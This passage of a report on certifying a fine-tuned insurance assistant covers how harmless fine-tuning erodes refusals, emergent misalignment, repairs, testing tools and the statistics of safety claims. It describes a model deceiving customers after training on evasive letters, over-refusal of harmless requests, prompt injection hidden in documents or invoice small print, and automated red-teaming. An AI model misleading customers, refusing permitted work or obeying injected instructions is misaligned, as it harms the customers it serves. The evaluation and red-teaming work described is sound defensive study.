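The simplest explanation is forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites older abilities that depend on the same weights. This fits the finding that Llama lost little safety when it trained on its own answers, which require little change to the weights. Forgetting may also explain the runs in which Guo and colleagues' models lost both their refusals and much of their general ability. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation where 100 examples remove most refusals, especially as Guo and colleagues could restore refusals with only ten examples of refusing. A model that had forgotten how to recognize a dangerous request would presumably need more than ten examples to relearn it.

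Another explanation, from later work by Qi and colleagues that Paramkusham cites, is that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal usually opens with something like "I'm sorry", which makes the rest of a refusal likely. The model has had much less training in how to stop after opening with "Certainly". The insurer's letters would probably open by thanking the customer and then give the help requested. Training on thousands of them makes helpful openings more likely, perhaps even where the base model would have apologised and declined.

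Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by starting every answer with an apology and letting the tuned model continue. Harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model that had received 10,000 safety examples and then 100 harmless ones, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 safety examples. The opening words matter a great deal, but a model can still give a harmful answer after apologising.

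Guo and colleagues propose that the model still recognises a harmful request, but that this recognition no longer controls its answer. They call the link between recognition and answer "routing". To look for it, they estimated how strongly each layer of the model favoured refusing or complying. After harmless training, the tendency to refuse still grew through the later layers, but the tendency to comply started earlier and became stronger.

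They then copied the internal state of the safe model's last layer into the tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A model calculates its next word directly from the output of that layer, so copying it would transfer the decision wherever the damage had occurred. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the damage lies in the last layer. The quick recovery with ten examples is better evidence that the model still recognises dangerous requests.

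These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right. Under all of them, harmless data can make a model less safe, so removing dangerous content from the training data is not enough. Selecting examples in other ways helps only a little. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to find the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. After training on those, Llama still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that found the most damage from examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics, which a reviewer looking for dangerous content would have no reason to remove.

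**Emergent misalignment** is a different problem, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. These questions need not be dangerous, so the problem goes beyond a loss of refusals.

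If the insurer's archive includes years of letters that talked customers out of valid claims, a model trained on them would probably learn to do the same. Betley and colleagues' result raises the possibility that it would also mislead people about other things. This is speculation, since evasive letters are very different from the insecure code in that study. A benchmark of dangerous requests would be a poor test for this, so the insurer would also have to read the model's answers to ordinary questions.

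### Preserving and repairing safety

Engineers can try to limit this damage during training. LoRA helps to some extent, as the table shows, but less as the training data grows. Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards weights that can shift slightly without much effect on the loss. After 100 examples, 32.7% of Qwen's answers were harmful with this method, compared with 63.6% after ordinary training of all the weights. After 5,000 examples the benefit had gone, with 60.3% harmful compared with 57.9%.

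Extra safety training before fine-tuning was no more reliable. The two Llama versions with extra training started with perfect safety scores, but after LoRA training on 5,000 examples they gave harmful answers to 58.8% and 31.2% of requests. The released version started with a worse score and ended between them, at 44.8%. The released version of Qwen ended safer than both Qwen versions with extra training.

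Paramkusham tested three ways of adding safety data during or after domain training, and none reduced harmful compliance in the two models that had safety training:

- **Preference tuning** on 5,000 pairs of replies had almost no effect. The DPO loss stayed at about 0.69, its value before any training.
- **Replay**, which mixes safety data into the domain data, made things worse by 9.6 percentage points on average. In one set-up, three seeds gave failure rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%.
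- **Merging** a separate safety adapter into the domain adapter changed harmful compliance by only 1.3 points, but it cost Gemma about four more points on the truthfulness benchmark.

The choice of safety data probably explains much of this. Paramkusham used replies that people had preferred in a general collection of conversations, most of which were helpful answers rather than refusals. Training Gemma on these replies alone raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. A supplier's "safety data" label is therefore not enough reason for the insurer to trust a dataset.

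Repairing a model after fine-tuning looks more promising. Guo and colleagues used dangerous requests paired with explicit refusals. Ten such pairs brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty pairs were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general exams mostly held steady, although one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The repair needs so few examples that any insurer could try it.

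However, a score of 0% on a benchmark of harmful requests does not show that an assistant is safe. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, and a general exam would not reveal excessive refusals. A model that refuses openly harmful requests might still comply with disguised ones. Repairing the model also produces a new checkpoint, so the insurer would have to test both its safety and the quality of the letters it writes.

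Repairs that don't change the weights can make a model refuse harmless requests. Starting every answer with an apology would be useless, because most customers ask for things they are entitled to. Nakao and Takemoto tried a gentler method on the 17 models with the highest violation rates. They added reminders to behave responsibly before and after each instruction, and the violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The effect on harmless instructions varied, and the four-billion-weight MedGemma model's refusal rate on them rose from 7% to 96.3%.

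### What the base model's results still tell the insurer

Assessing a base model is more useful for ruling it out than for approving it. TinyLlama complied with all of the harmful requests in Paramkusham's test before fine-tuning and with at least 97% of them afterwards. Ordinary domain training is unlikely to teach a model to refuse harmful requests if its developer didn't, so a poor result is a good reason to choose another model or plan for a lot of safety training.

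The insurer can infer much less from a good result. The released versions of Llama and Qwen gave harmful answers at rates within about one percentage point of each other, but after identical LoRA training one gave them about five times as often as the other. The insurer cannot add a standard allowance for fine-tuning to the supplier's failure rate, because the studies differ on the size of the change and sometimes on its direction. Most of the studies are also of open-weight models with one to eight billion weights. The few larger comparisons have mixed results, and hosted models have safeguards that make the effect of training hard to isolate.

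The base model's results are still useful for comparison. The insurer can send the same requests to the base model and its own checkpoint, with the same instructions and temperature, and repeat the test several times. If the base model refuses 99% of requests for other people's data and the checkpoint refuses 90%, the insurer's training probably caused the drop. The insurer can then change the letters, train for fewer passes or attempt a repair. The supplier's tests can also help it decide what to look for, since training on a few thousand letters about home and motor insurance is unlikely to remove any dangerous knowledge the base model had. But every figure in the certificate has to come from tests of the checkpoint the insurer intends to release.

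## What do assessment tools measure, and how accurately?

To get figures for its checkpoint, the insurer has to define a failure, collect inputs, run the application on them, grade the outputs, combine the grades into a score and compare the score with a limit. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous assistant look safe or a safe one look dangerous, and the insurer can't detect the mistake from the final score alone.

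### One assessment from start to finish

If the insurer wants to know how often the assistant misstates what a policy covers, its staff first have to decide what counts as a misstatement. "Your policy covers burst pipes" is wrong if the policy excludes them. The reply is harder to classify if the policy pays only when someone has been living in the home, because it is then true for most customers but false for one who has spent three months abroad. Unless the claims handlers agree in advance how to grade such cases, they will grade the same reply differently.

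The staff then draw 2,000 routine questions from recent correspondence and add 1,000 difficult ones, such as those from customers who hold two policies. They leave out every letter in the training data, since the model may have memorised the reply. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Samples of that size are large enough to find common faults but far too small to establish a low failure rate.

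The engineers run the application with the same instructions, documents, filters and temperature setting that it will use with customers. They start a new conversation for each question, so that one answer cannot influence the next, and save the passages the retrieval software supplied. IMDA recommends repeating at least part of the test because answers can vary between runs.

A program, another model or a person grades each reply. A program gives the same verdict every time and works well for fixed patterns such as phone numbers, but it may not recognise that "we'll pay for the damage" and "you're covered for this" mean the same thing. A model can handle paraphrases and grade thousands of replies quickly. However, IMDA warns that model graders can change their verdicts between runs, rate longer answers higher and have the same weaknesses as the application they are testing.

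Long replies need finer grading, because one reply can contain both true and false statements. IMDA suggests splitting it into separate claims and calculating two figures:

precision = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the reply

completeness = accurate claims in the reply / all claims in the expected answer

If a full answer would contain six claims and a reply makes five, four of them accurate, the reply's precision is 80% (four of five) and its completeness is 67% (four of six). IMDA notes that a question-answering service might put precision first, since users can ask a follow-up question. Putting precision first is risky for an insurer, because a customer who doesn't know about an exclusion won't ask about it.

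The grades also need to be weighted by how often each type of question comes up in real conversations. Suppose the assistant gets 6 of the 2,000 routine questions wrong and 30 of the 1,000 difficult ones. Its overall error rate in the test is 1.2%. But if difficult questions make up only 5% of real conversations, the expected rate in use is 95% × 0.3% + 5% × 3%, or about 0.4%. Both rates are above the insurer's limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), so the assistant fails.

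IMDA recommends setting the limit before the test, to prevent people from "moving goalposts" once they see the results. It also allows them to revise the limit afterwards if they can justify the change, for example because they have added a downstream safeguard. Allowing revisions makes sense for a company managing its own risks, but in a certificate it would be open to abuse, so the insurer should publish the original limit alongside the revised one.

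### What different kinds of test add

Benchmarks make it easy to compare the insurer's checkpoint with the base model or a later checkpoint. The public set from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, has 100 prompts in each of 12 categories of harm. None of the prompts concerns the insurer's policies, and a fixed set can reveal only faults that its designers anticipated. IMDA also considers benchmarks poorly suited to long conversations, in which an assistant may fail only after several messages.

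Red teaming can find faults that nobody anticipated, because testers adapt to each reply. In an automated version, an attacking model writes a prompt, scores the reply and rewrites the prompt until the target's defences fail. IMDA describes how the testing firm Prism Eval used this method to test Changi Airport's customer-service chatbot for six kinds of behaviour, including misinformation and help with illegal activities. Testers can also act as confused customers rather than attackers.

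A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and the number of messages it took indicates how much effort an attacker would need. The success rate of such attacks does not measure how often the model will fail in ordinary use. If a red team extracts an address in 12 of 200 attempts, the insurer cannot conclude that 6% of its conversations will leak data, because the testers chose inputs that were likely to cause leaks.

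Experts can recognise errors that read like good answers. When the Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA built GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises court judgments, they scored the summaries automatically for shared wording and factual accuracy. IMDA reports that people then read the summaries as a final check for subtle mistakes. Claims handlers could check statements about insurance cover, but someone trained in crisis support should check replies to people in distress. Experts are too slow to grade everything, so they should focus on the worst risks and on checking the automatic grader.

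Application-specific tests come closest to what the insurer needs. IMDA gives the example of Tookitaki's assistant, which summarises suspected money laundering for bank investigators. An outside tester, Resaro, used 400 samples, 100 of which contained realistic faults such as missing values, and compared the facts in each summary with the underlying case. In another project, testers of a public health chatbot found that synthetic prompts were not enough without realistic user behaviour. The insurer could likewise include questions with the wrong policy number or no date of loss in its tests.

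### Microsoft's checks on fine-tuned models

Microsoft automatically tests some models that customers fine-tune on its service. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of content. If the model produces them too often, the customer cannot deploy it and has to revise the training data.

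The customer cannot change the limits, which removes the temptation to lower them, but Microsoft's description doesn't state the permitted severity or rate, or the number of simulated conversations. The service keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". A pass therefore means that the model produced four kinds of harmful content less often than some unstated limit, which is too vague for a certificate that has to name its standard.

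Checking the finished model is more useful than screening the letters, because harmless letters would pass the screening and could still weaken the model's refusals. Neither check would test for wrong statements about insurance cover or leaks of customer records. The checks would test for some dangerous advice, such as encouragement to self-harm, but not for a suggestion that a customer go back into a burnt house to photograph the contents for a claim.

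In November 2025, Microsoft still labelled these checks a preview and listed them as applying to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. The list did not include GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, which Microsoft's service can also fine-tune, or any open-weight model like the insurer's.

### One model attacks and another grades

For finished applications, Microsoft offers a separate service called Foundry risk and safety evaluations. The customer connects the application to the service, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o model sends it hostile prompts. Another GPT-4o model labels the severity of each reply from "very low" to "high" and gives a reason. The main result is the defect rate, the share of replies above a chosen severity. The service checks for the same four kinds of content and for copyrighted material. It also tests whether an attacker can override the application's instructions, directly or through text hidden in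 an email, document or website.

This is a better test for the insurer than a check on the model alone, because it includes the filters and documents. But its coverage has large gaps, which Microsoft described in its documentation as of April 2026. The test for hateful content covers some groups defined by gender, race or nationality but leaves out disability, sexuality and religion. Microsoft calls its definitions of sexual, violent and self-harm content preliminary. The service works best in English, and Microsoft does not intend it to replace manual red teaming aimed at an application's own subject and users.

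Microsoft checked the grader by having it and human reviewers score the same 500 short English texts for each type of risk, on a scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft then counted how often the two scores matched exactly, within one point or within two points. The scores matched often for sexual and self-harm content and less often for violence and hate. Part of the disagreement arose because the reviewers and the grader followed somewhat different instructions.

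Microsoft published no match rates with this description, and even a high rate would be weak evidence. Two graders who picked scores at random would match within two points 53% of the time. If 95% of the texts were harmless, a grader that labeled everything harmless would agree with a perfect reviewer on 95% of them while missing every harmful one. The insurer would need to know how often the grader misses harmful replies and how often it flags harmless ones.

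A low defect rate means that one model's attacks seldom drew replies that a closely related model rated as severe. If GPT-4o is bad at recognising some kind of harm, the attacker may not test for it and the grader may miss it. The content labels also do not cover factual accuracy or personal data, so a polite reply that gave out another customer's address would not count towards the content defect rate. The insurer would have to test separately for at least two of its three failures. Microsoft wants a person to review the results before deciding whether to release an application.

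### Singapore's Starter Kit

The Starter Kit is a guide to help organisations design tests for their own applications. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, drawing on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in real tests, and AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* still listed the guide in August. Version 1.0 covers five risks. In February, AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, part of the documentation for the free software that runs the tests, Moonshot, still listed only four, leaving out bias.

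Hallucination and inaccuracy, the first of the five, includes the insurer's most frequent failure. IMDA recommends comparing replies with expected answers and checking that the assistant declines questions outside its subject. If the application uses retrieval, IMDA also recommends testing whether the software finds the right passages and whether the model bases its reply on them. The second test measures grounding, the share of claims in the reply that the retrieved passages support. A reply can score 100% on grounding and still be wrong, for example if the software retrieved last year's policy.

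Bias in decision making matters if the assistant tells people whether to make a claim. The insurer could test for it by comparing error rates between groups of customers, which requires known correct answers and a large enough sample from each group. A simpler test is to change one irrelevant detail, for example by sending the same question about a burst pipe under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and count how often the assistant changes its answer about whether the damage is covered.

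Organisations test for undesirable content by measuring which kinds of harmful reply the assistant produces and how easily someone can elicit them. IMDA's definition of undesirable content includes encouragement of self-harm and unqualified or misleading advice on high-risk subjects, so it covers much of what the insurer fears for people in distress. IMDA also recommends checking for excessive refusals. The benchmark XSTest does this with 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to make one's wife explode with laughter.

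To test for data leakage, staff can plant canaries, invented records that exist only to reveal leaks. The insurer could add a fictitious policyholder to its customer database and ask the assistant for her address in many ways. If the address appears in a reply, it must have come from the database, and a simple program can detect it. IMDA also recommends counting cases where the assistant agrees to disclose something but gets it wrong. An assistant that agrees to give a customer's address and then invents one has leaked nothing, but it may leak a real address next time.

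Finally, the guide covers adversarial prompts, which are meant to override the application's safeguards. The attacker may type them directly or hide them in material that the application reads. For instance, a fraudster could put an instruction in small print on a plumber's invoice and paste the text into the chat.

An application passes by meeting limits that the organisation chose for itself, so one company's pass may mean much less than another's. IMDA suggests basing limits on the performance of human staff, the base model or the previous version. The insurer could grade a sample of its clerks' old letters and require the assistant to make fewer mistakes. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, IMDA calls for "hard gates" that permit no failures on the benchmark. It concedes that a passing application may still produce such content in unusual cases.

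Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government chatbots, by default requires 95% of replies to be safe, so an application could give 80 unsafe replies to Litmus's 1,600 prompts and still pass. Unsafe replies should be less common in ordinary use, because the prompts are meant to provoke them and most real users are not trying to do that. Litmus's developers would investigate any single failure on the most serious subjects, whatever the overall score.

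The Starter Kit nominally covers all three of the insurer's failures, but the insurer has to write most of the tests. IMDA offers no standard benchmark for data leakage because each application has access to different data. Moonshot does include a ready-made test. In AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user picks a number of prompts, GPT-4o grades the replies and the software gives an overall rating from A to E. An A would be weak evidence that the insurer's customers are protected unless the prompts asked for records that the assistant could reach.

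IMDA advises organisations to report how much scores vary between runs, with a confidence interval around the average, and to read the individual failures. A terrible score may be the fault of the scoring rather than the application, as happened to Paramkusham, so trying a small test before a large one saves effort. IMDA's guide is less reliable on rare failures. It estimates that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but at that rate 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure.

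### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true failure rate, the grader will flag a share q of all replies:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part consists of real failures and the second of false alarms. Rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

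p = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of the assistant's replies. The true failure rate is then (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 conversations, the numbers would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 102 | 12 | 114 |
| Acceptable replies | 198 | 9,688 | 9,886 |
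| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

About two-thirds of the replies the grader flags are acceptable. It correctly passes 98% of acceptable replies, but there are so many of them that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the real failures.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the true specificity is 99%, the same 3% flag rate implies a failure rate of 2.2%. If it is 97%, every flag could be a false alarm and the estimated failure rate is zero. An error in sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%. A negative estimate means that the assumed specificity is too low or that chance has produced unusually few flags.

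This makes an ordinary grader almost useless for checking the insurer's limit of 1 wrong statement in 1,000 conversations. With the same 98% specificity, the grader would flag about 200 of 10,000 replies from a perfect assistant and about 209 from one at the limit. Chance typically moves the count by about 14, so the insurer could not tell the two assistants apart.

The insurer could avoid much of this problem by having claims handlers read every flagged reply. In the example, they would read 300 replies, find 102 real failures and divide by the grader's sensitivity of 90% to get an estimate of about 113. False alarms would no longer affect the estimate. But the insurer would still need to know the sensitivity, which it can measure only by having people look for failures that the grader missed.

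Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the material being graded. A grader that catches crude insults may miss a courteous reply that gives the wrong excess, so a figure from one test cannot be assumed to hold for another. Choosing a grader also involves a trade-off, because one that misses fewer failures often raises more false alarms. IMDA reports that Moonshot pairs AILuminate with the grader Llama Guard 2 because this grader misses fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives, which is a sensible choice when a missed failure is dangerous.

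### A pass-or-fail test with an imperfect grader

A corrected failure rate is not enough for a certificate, because the insurer can only estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that accounts for this uncertainty. It uses a small sample labelled by people and a much larger one labelled only by the grader. The test is designed so that a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit passes no more than 5% of the time, or whatever share the tester chooses.

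Suppose the insurer wants to show that fewer than 10% of replies leave out something the customer needs to know, such as the excess. Claims handlers label 250 replies and find 20 with omissions. The grader labels the same replies and flags 18 of those 20, along with 5 of the 230 complete replies, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated specificity is 97.8%.

The next step converts the limit on real failures, L, into a limit on flags, L′:

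L′ = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × L

This is the earlier correction in reverse. With L at 10%, L′ is 11.0%, so an assistant exactly at the limit would have about 11% of its replies flagged. The grader then labels another 10,000 replies. Since all these figures are uncertain, Feng and colleagues subtract a safety margin to get the cut-off:

cut-off = L′ − 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × s(1 − s)/f + (1 − L)² × t(1 − t)/g )

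Here n is the number of replies that only the grader labelled, s is the grader's sensitivity and t is its specificity. The human sample contains f failures and g acceptable replies. The three terms under the root represent the uncertainty in the share of flags, the sensitivity and the specificity. The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a wrong pass.

In this example the cut-off is 9.1%, so the assistant passes if the grader flags 840 of the 10,000 replies, or 8.4%. The human labels alone would not have been enough, because they show a failure rate of 8% and a comparable test on only 250 replies would require less than 6.9%.

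Over nine-tenths of the quantity under the square root comes from the small human sample, so having the grader label another 100,000 replies would hardly help. If the insurer knew the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the cut-off would rise to 10.4%, and more good assistants would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference in performance the "Oracle Gap". The main way to narrow it is to pay people to label more replies.

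Feng and colleagues also worked out when the large sample is worth using at all. The test is more likely to pass a good model than human labels alone only if

(s + t − 1)² > ( L² × s(1 − s)/p + (1 − L)² × t(1 − t)/(1 − p) ) / ( p(1 − p) )

where p is the true failure rate. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, this requires a failure rate of about 3% or more, even when the limit is close to that rate. If the insurer's limit were 1 in 1,000 and the true rate half that, the grader would need a specificity of about 99.98%. The method is thus good for common faults such as incomplete replies and poor for the rare ones that worry the insurer most.

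The experiments support the method within that range. Feng and colleagues tested it on small models that classified abusive comments and on replies from Alpaca-7B, with Llama models as graders. The method kept wrong passes under control and beat human labels alone when the grader was good. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still. It uses the human labels to correct the grader's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their method shows what kind of mistake a grader makes, which helps people choose a better grader.

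The insurer could easily violate the test's assumptions. Both samples have to be random draws from the same population of conversations. If claims handlers label last year's letters and the grader labels this month's chats, the sensitivity and specificity may be wrong for the chats. The insurer also has to choose its grader using separate data, because picking the grader that did best on the 250 replies would make that grader look more accurate than it is.

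The human labels also have to be correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for subjective questions, where reviewers disagree. Two claims handlers can check the policy wording to see whether a reply misstated the excess, but they have no such document for deciding whether a reply to a grieving customer was dangerous.

The 5% limit on wrong passes is approximate. Feng and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples and the number of failures in the human sample grow. If that sample contained three failures and the grader caught all three, the formula would put the grader's sensitivity at exactly 100%, with no margin for error. Feng and colleagues suggest using exact statistical bounds instead in such cases. Exact bounds would not help an insurer testing for data leaks if its human sample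 contained no leaks. Staff could write fake leaks to see whether the grader flags them, but the resulting sensitivity would apply only to the kinds of leak they had thought of.

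## How many clean tests does a safety claim need?

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes, the assistant answers every test question acceptably, and the questions are a random sample of what policyholders will ask after release. The insurer can then conclude that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of tests, but not that it is zero.

### The rule of three

If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations, each test conversation has a 1 − p chance of going well. The chance that n independent tests all go well is

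chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting studies that record no events.

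| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column shows the worst case consistent with each result, not a prediction. After 299 clean tests, the insurer could truthfully say it had found no failures, but its assistant might still fail 100 customers a day. Supporting a limit of one failure a day takes about 30,000 clean tests, equal to three full days of traffic. The insurer's draft certificate allows 1 wrong statement in 1,000 conversations, so its test of 3,000 questions is just large enough if every answer is right.

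Making the limit on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many clean tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to a limit of one failure in a billion runs, which would take roughly three billion clean runs. Accepting less confidence saves few tests by comparison. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies software that controls a simulated robot, needs about 45 clean runs for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, and would need 59 at 95% confidence.

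### A test with failures in it

A single wrong answer doesn't necessarily rule out certification, but it makes the test longer. The exact upper bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate at which a test would produce that few wrong answers or fewer only 5% of the time. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs about 4,700 tests if one answer is wrong, 6,300 if two are and 7,800 if three are. Four wrong answers in 3,000 tests would give an upper bound of about 0.3%, three times the limit.

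The insurer must choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, finds one failure and continues to 4,742, hoping to find no more. An assistant exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and a third stage raises this to about 9.4%. *CORE-RL* recommends adding tests only while certification still looks achievable, which saves money but needs a bound that accounts for repeated looks at the results. Such bounds exist, and according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* they widen the margin without changing how the number of tests grows.

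A test that allows no errors also rejects most good assistants. An assistant that errs in 1 of 2,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, would complete 2,995 test conversations without an error only 22% of the time. A test of about 19,400 conversations that allowed 12 errors would pass the same assistant about four times in five, but would pass one at the permitted limit only 5% of the time. The insurer pays for a larger test partly to reduce the risk that a good assistant fails by chance.

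### When a clean result is good evidence

Kaur uses the same formula to calculate the risk of false certification. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, it has a 73.1% chance of a clean result on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the chance is 59.4%. Bringing the chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. But for a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

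The 73.1% is the chance that a model with this failure rate passes, not the chance that a model is unsafe once it has passed. To work out how likely the insurer's assistant is to be unsafe after a clean test, an assessor also needs to estimate how likely it was to be unsafe before the test.

Kaur includes this prior view by comparing two possibilities, in which the assistant has either an elevated failure rate p or half that rate. A clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

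[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

When p is 0.1% and there are 520 prompts, the multiplier is 0.77. An assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance. Halving the odds of the higher rate takes 138 clean tests when p is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1% and 138,629 when it is 0.001%.

Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 tests and proves two theorems about a boundary at 0.0014%, or roughly 1 failure in 72,000. Within that limit, clean tests can at least halve the odds for any elevated rate above the boundary, but not for any rate below it, however varied the prompts are. At 10,000 conversations a day, the boundary is about one failure a week.

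Halving the odds that an assistant is unsafe is a low standard. If releasing an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, an assessor who started with even odds should want to reduce them to 1 in 100. This takes 915 clean tests at an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Under this stricter standard, the boundary rises to about one failure a day.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company that might gain if customers came to distrust fixed benchmarks. However, anyone can check the algebra with a calculator, and Kaur doesn't claim it is new. Kaur also defends using benchmarks to test for common failures. With 520 prompts and an elevated failure rate of 1%, a clean result shifts the odds more than one observed failure does, because the elevated rate would usually produce about five failures.

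The budget of 100,000 tests is more open to dispute. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), generating and automatically grading 11,250 answers cost an estimated $0.95. Even at ten times that price per answer, 100,000 answers would cost less than $100. The insurer would run out of distinct, realistic questions and people to check the grades long before it ran out of money for computing.

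When a failure is too rare to measure directly, testers can sometimes count a more common event that precedes it. For data leaks, they could count every time the assistant retrieves another customer's record, whether or not the customer's address appears in the reply. If every leak must begin with such a retrieval, an upper limit on the rate of retrievals is also an upper limit on the rate of leaks.

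### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

An attempt by a skilled red team can provide more evidence than a benchmark prompt, but only if the team succeeds more often against unsafe systems than against safe ones. Suppose a team extracts customer data from 90% of leaky assistants and appears to succeed against 10% of acceptable ones, perhaps because graders mistake invented addresses for real ones. If it fails against the insurer's assistant, the odds that the assistant is leaky fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails against 10% of leaky assistants and 90% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence against an elevated failure rate of 0.1%.

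Another team might also succeed against 90% of leaky assistants but appear to succeed against 85% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by this team would cut the odds that an assistant is leaky by a third, and five together would still provide less evidence than one failure by the first team. Both teams could advertise the same 90% success rate. Kaur invented these numbers as an illustration, and real red teams rarely publish either rate.

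The insurer could estimate the success rate against leaky assistants by building one with the privacy filter switched off and hiring the team to attack it. The rate against acceptable assistants is harder to measure, because the insurer needs an assistant it already knows is acceptable. The insurer has to count campaigns rather than messages. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Counting them as 100 independent tests would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

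### A framework based on Hoeffding's inequality

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then samples inputs and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate without looking inside the model.

The statistical part relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from the true average. For a margin m at 95% confidence, the one-sided version requires

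n = ln(20) / (2m²)

A margin of one percentage point requires 14,979 tests. The number of tests is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 points requires about 1.5 million. With 15,000 clean tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while the exact calculation gives 0.02%.

Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative because it works for any scores between 0 and 1 and has to allow for the most variable case, in which half the tests fail. When only 1% fail, the variance of the results is about 25 times smaller, but the formula doesn't account for this. Levy and Perl use it because their method scores each input by how often small changes would cause an error, rather than as a simple pass or failure. They acknowledge that the bound could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

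Their worked example is a car's emergency braking system with an aviation-style limit of one failure in a billion hours. Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many tests are needed. At 99% confidence and a margin of error of one in a billion, the developer would need more than two quintillion tests. Nobody could run that many, so the example only illustrates the procedure.

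The method is a poor fit for the insurer in other ways. Its scoring step assumes that a model's confidence in its runner-up answer is normally distributed, which often isn't true for language models given text with typing errors. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks. For a pass-or-fail question such as whether the assistant misstated the cover, the exact bound is simpler and needs far fewer tests.

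### Near-duplicate questions

The rule of three applies to independent tests. Suppose the insurer's staff write 120 situations and ask a model to reword each one 25 times, giving 3,000 questions. An assistant that misunderstands the rule about empty homes will probably get most of the 25 questions about empty homes wrong, and one that understands it will probably get most of them right.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

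effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if results within a group are always the same. With m at 25 and ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 questions give as much information as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. With ρ at 0.9, they give as much as 133 independent questions, and the bound is over 2%.

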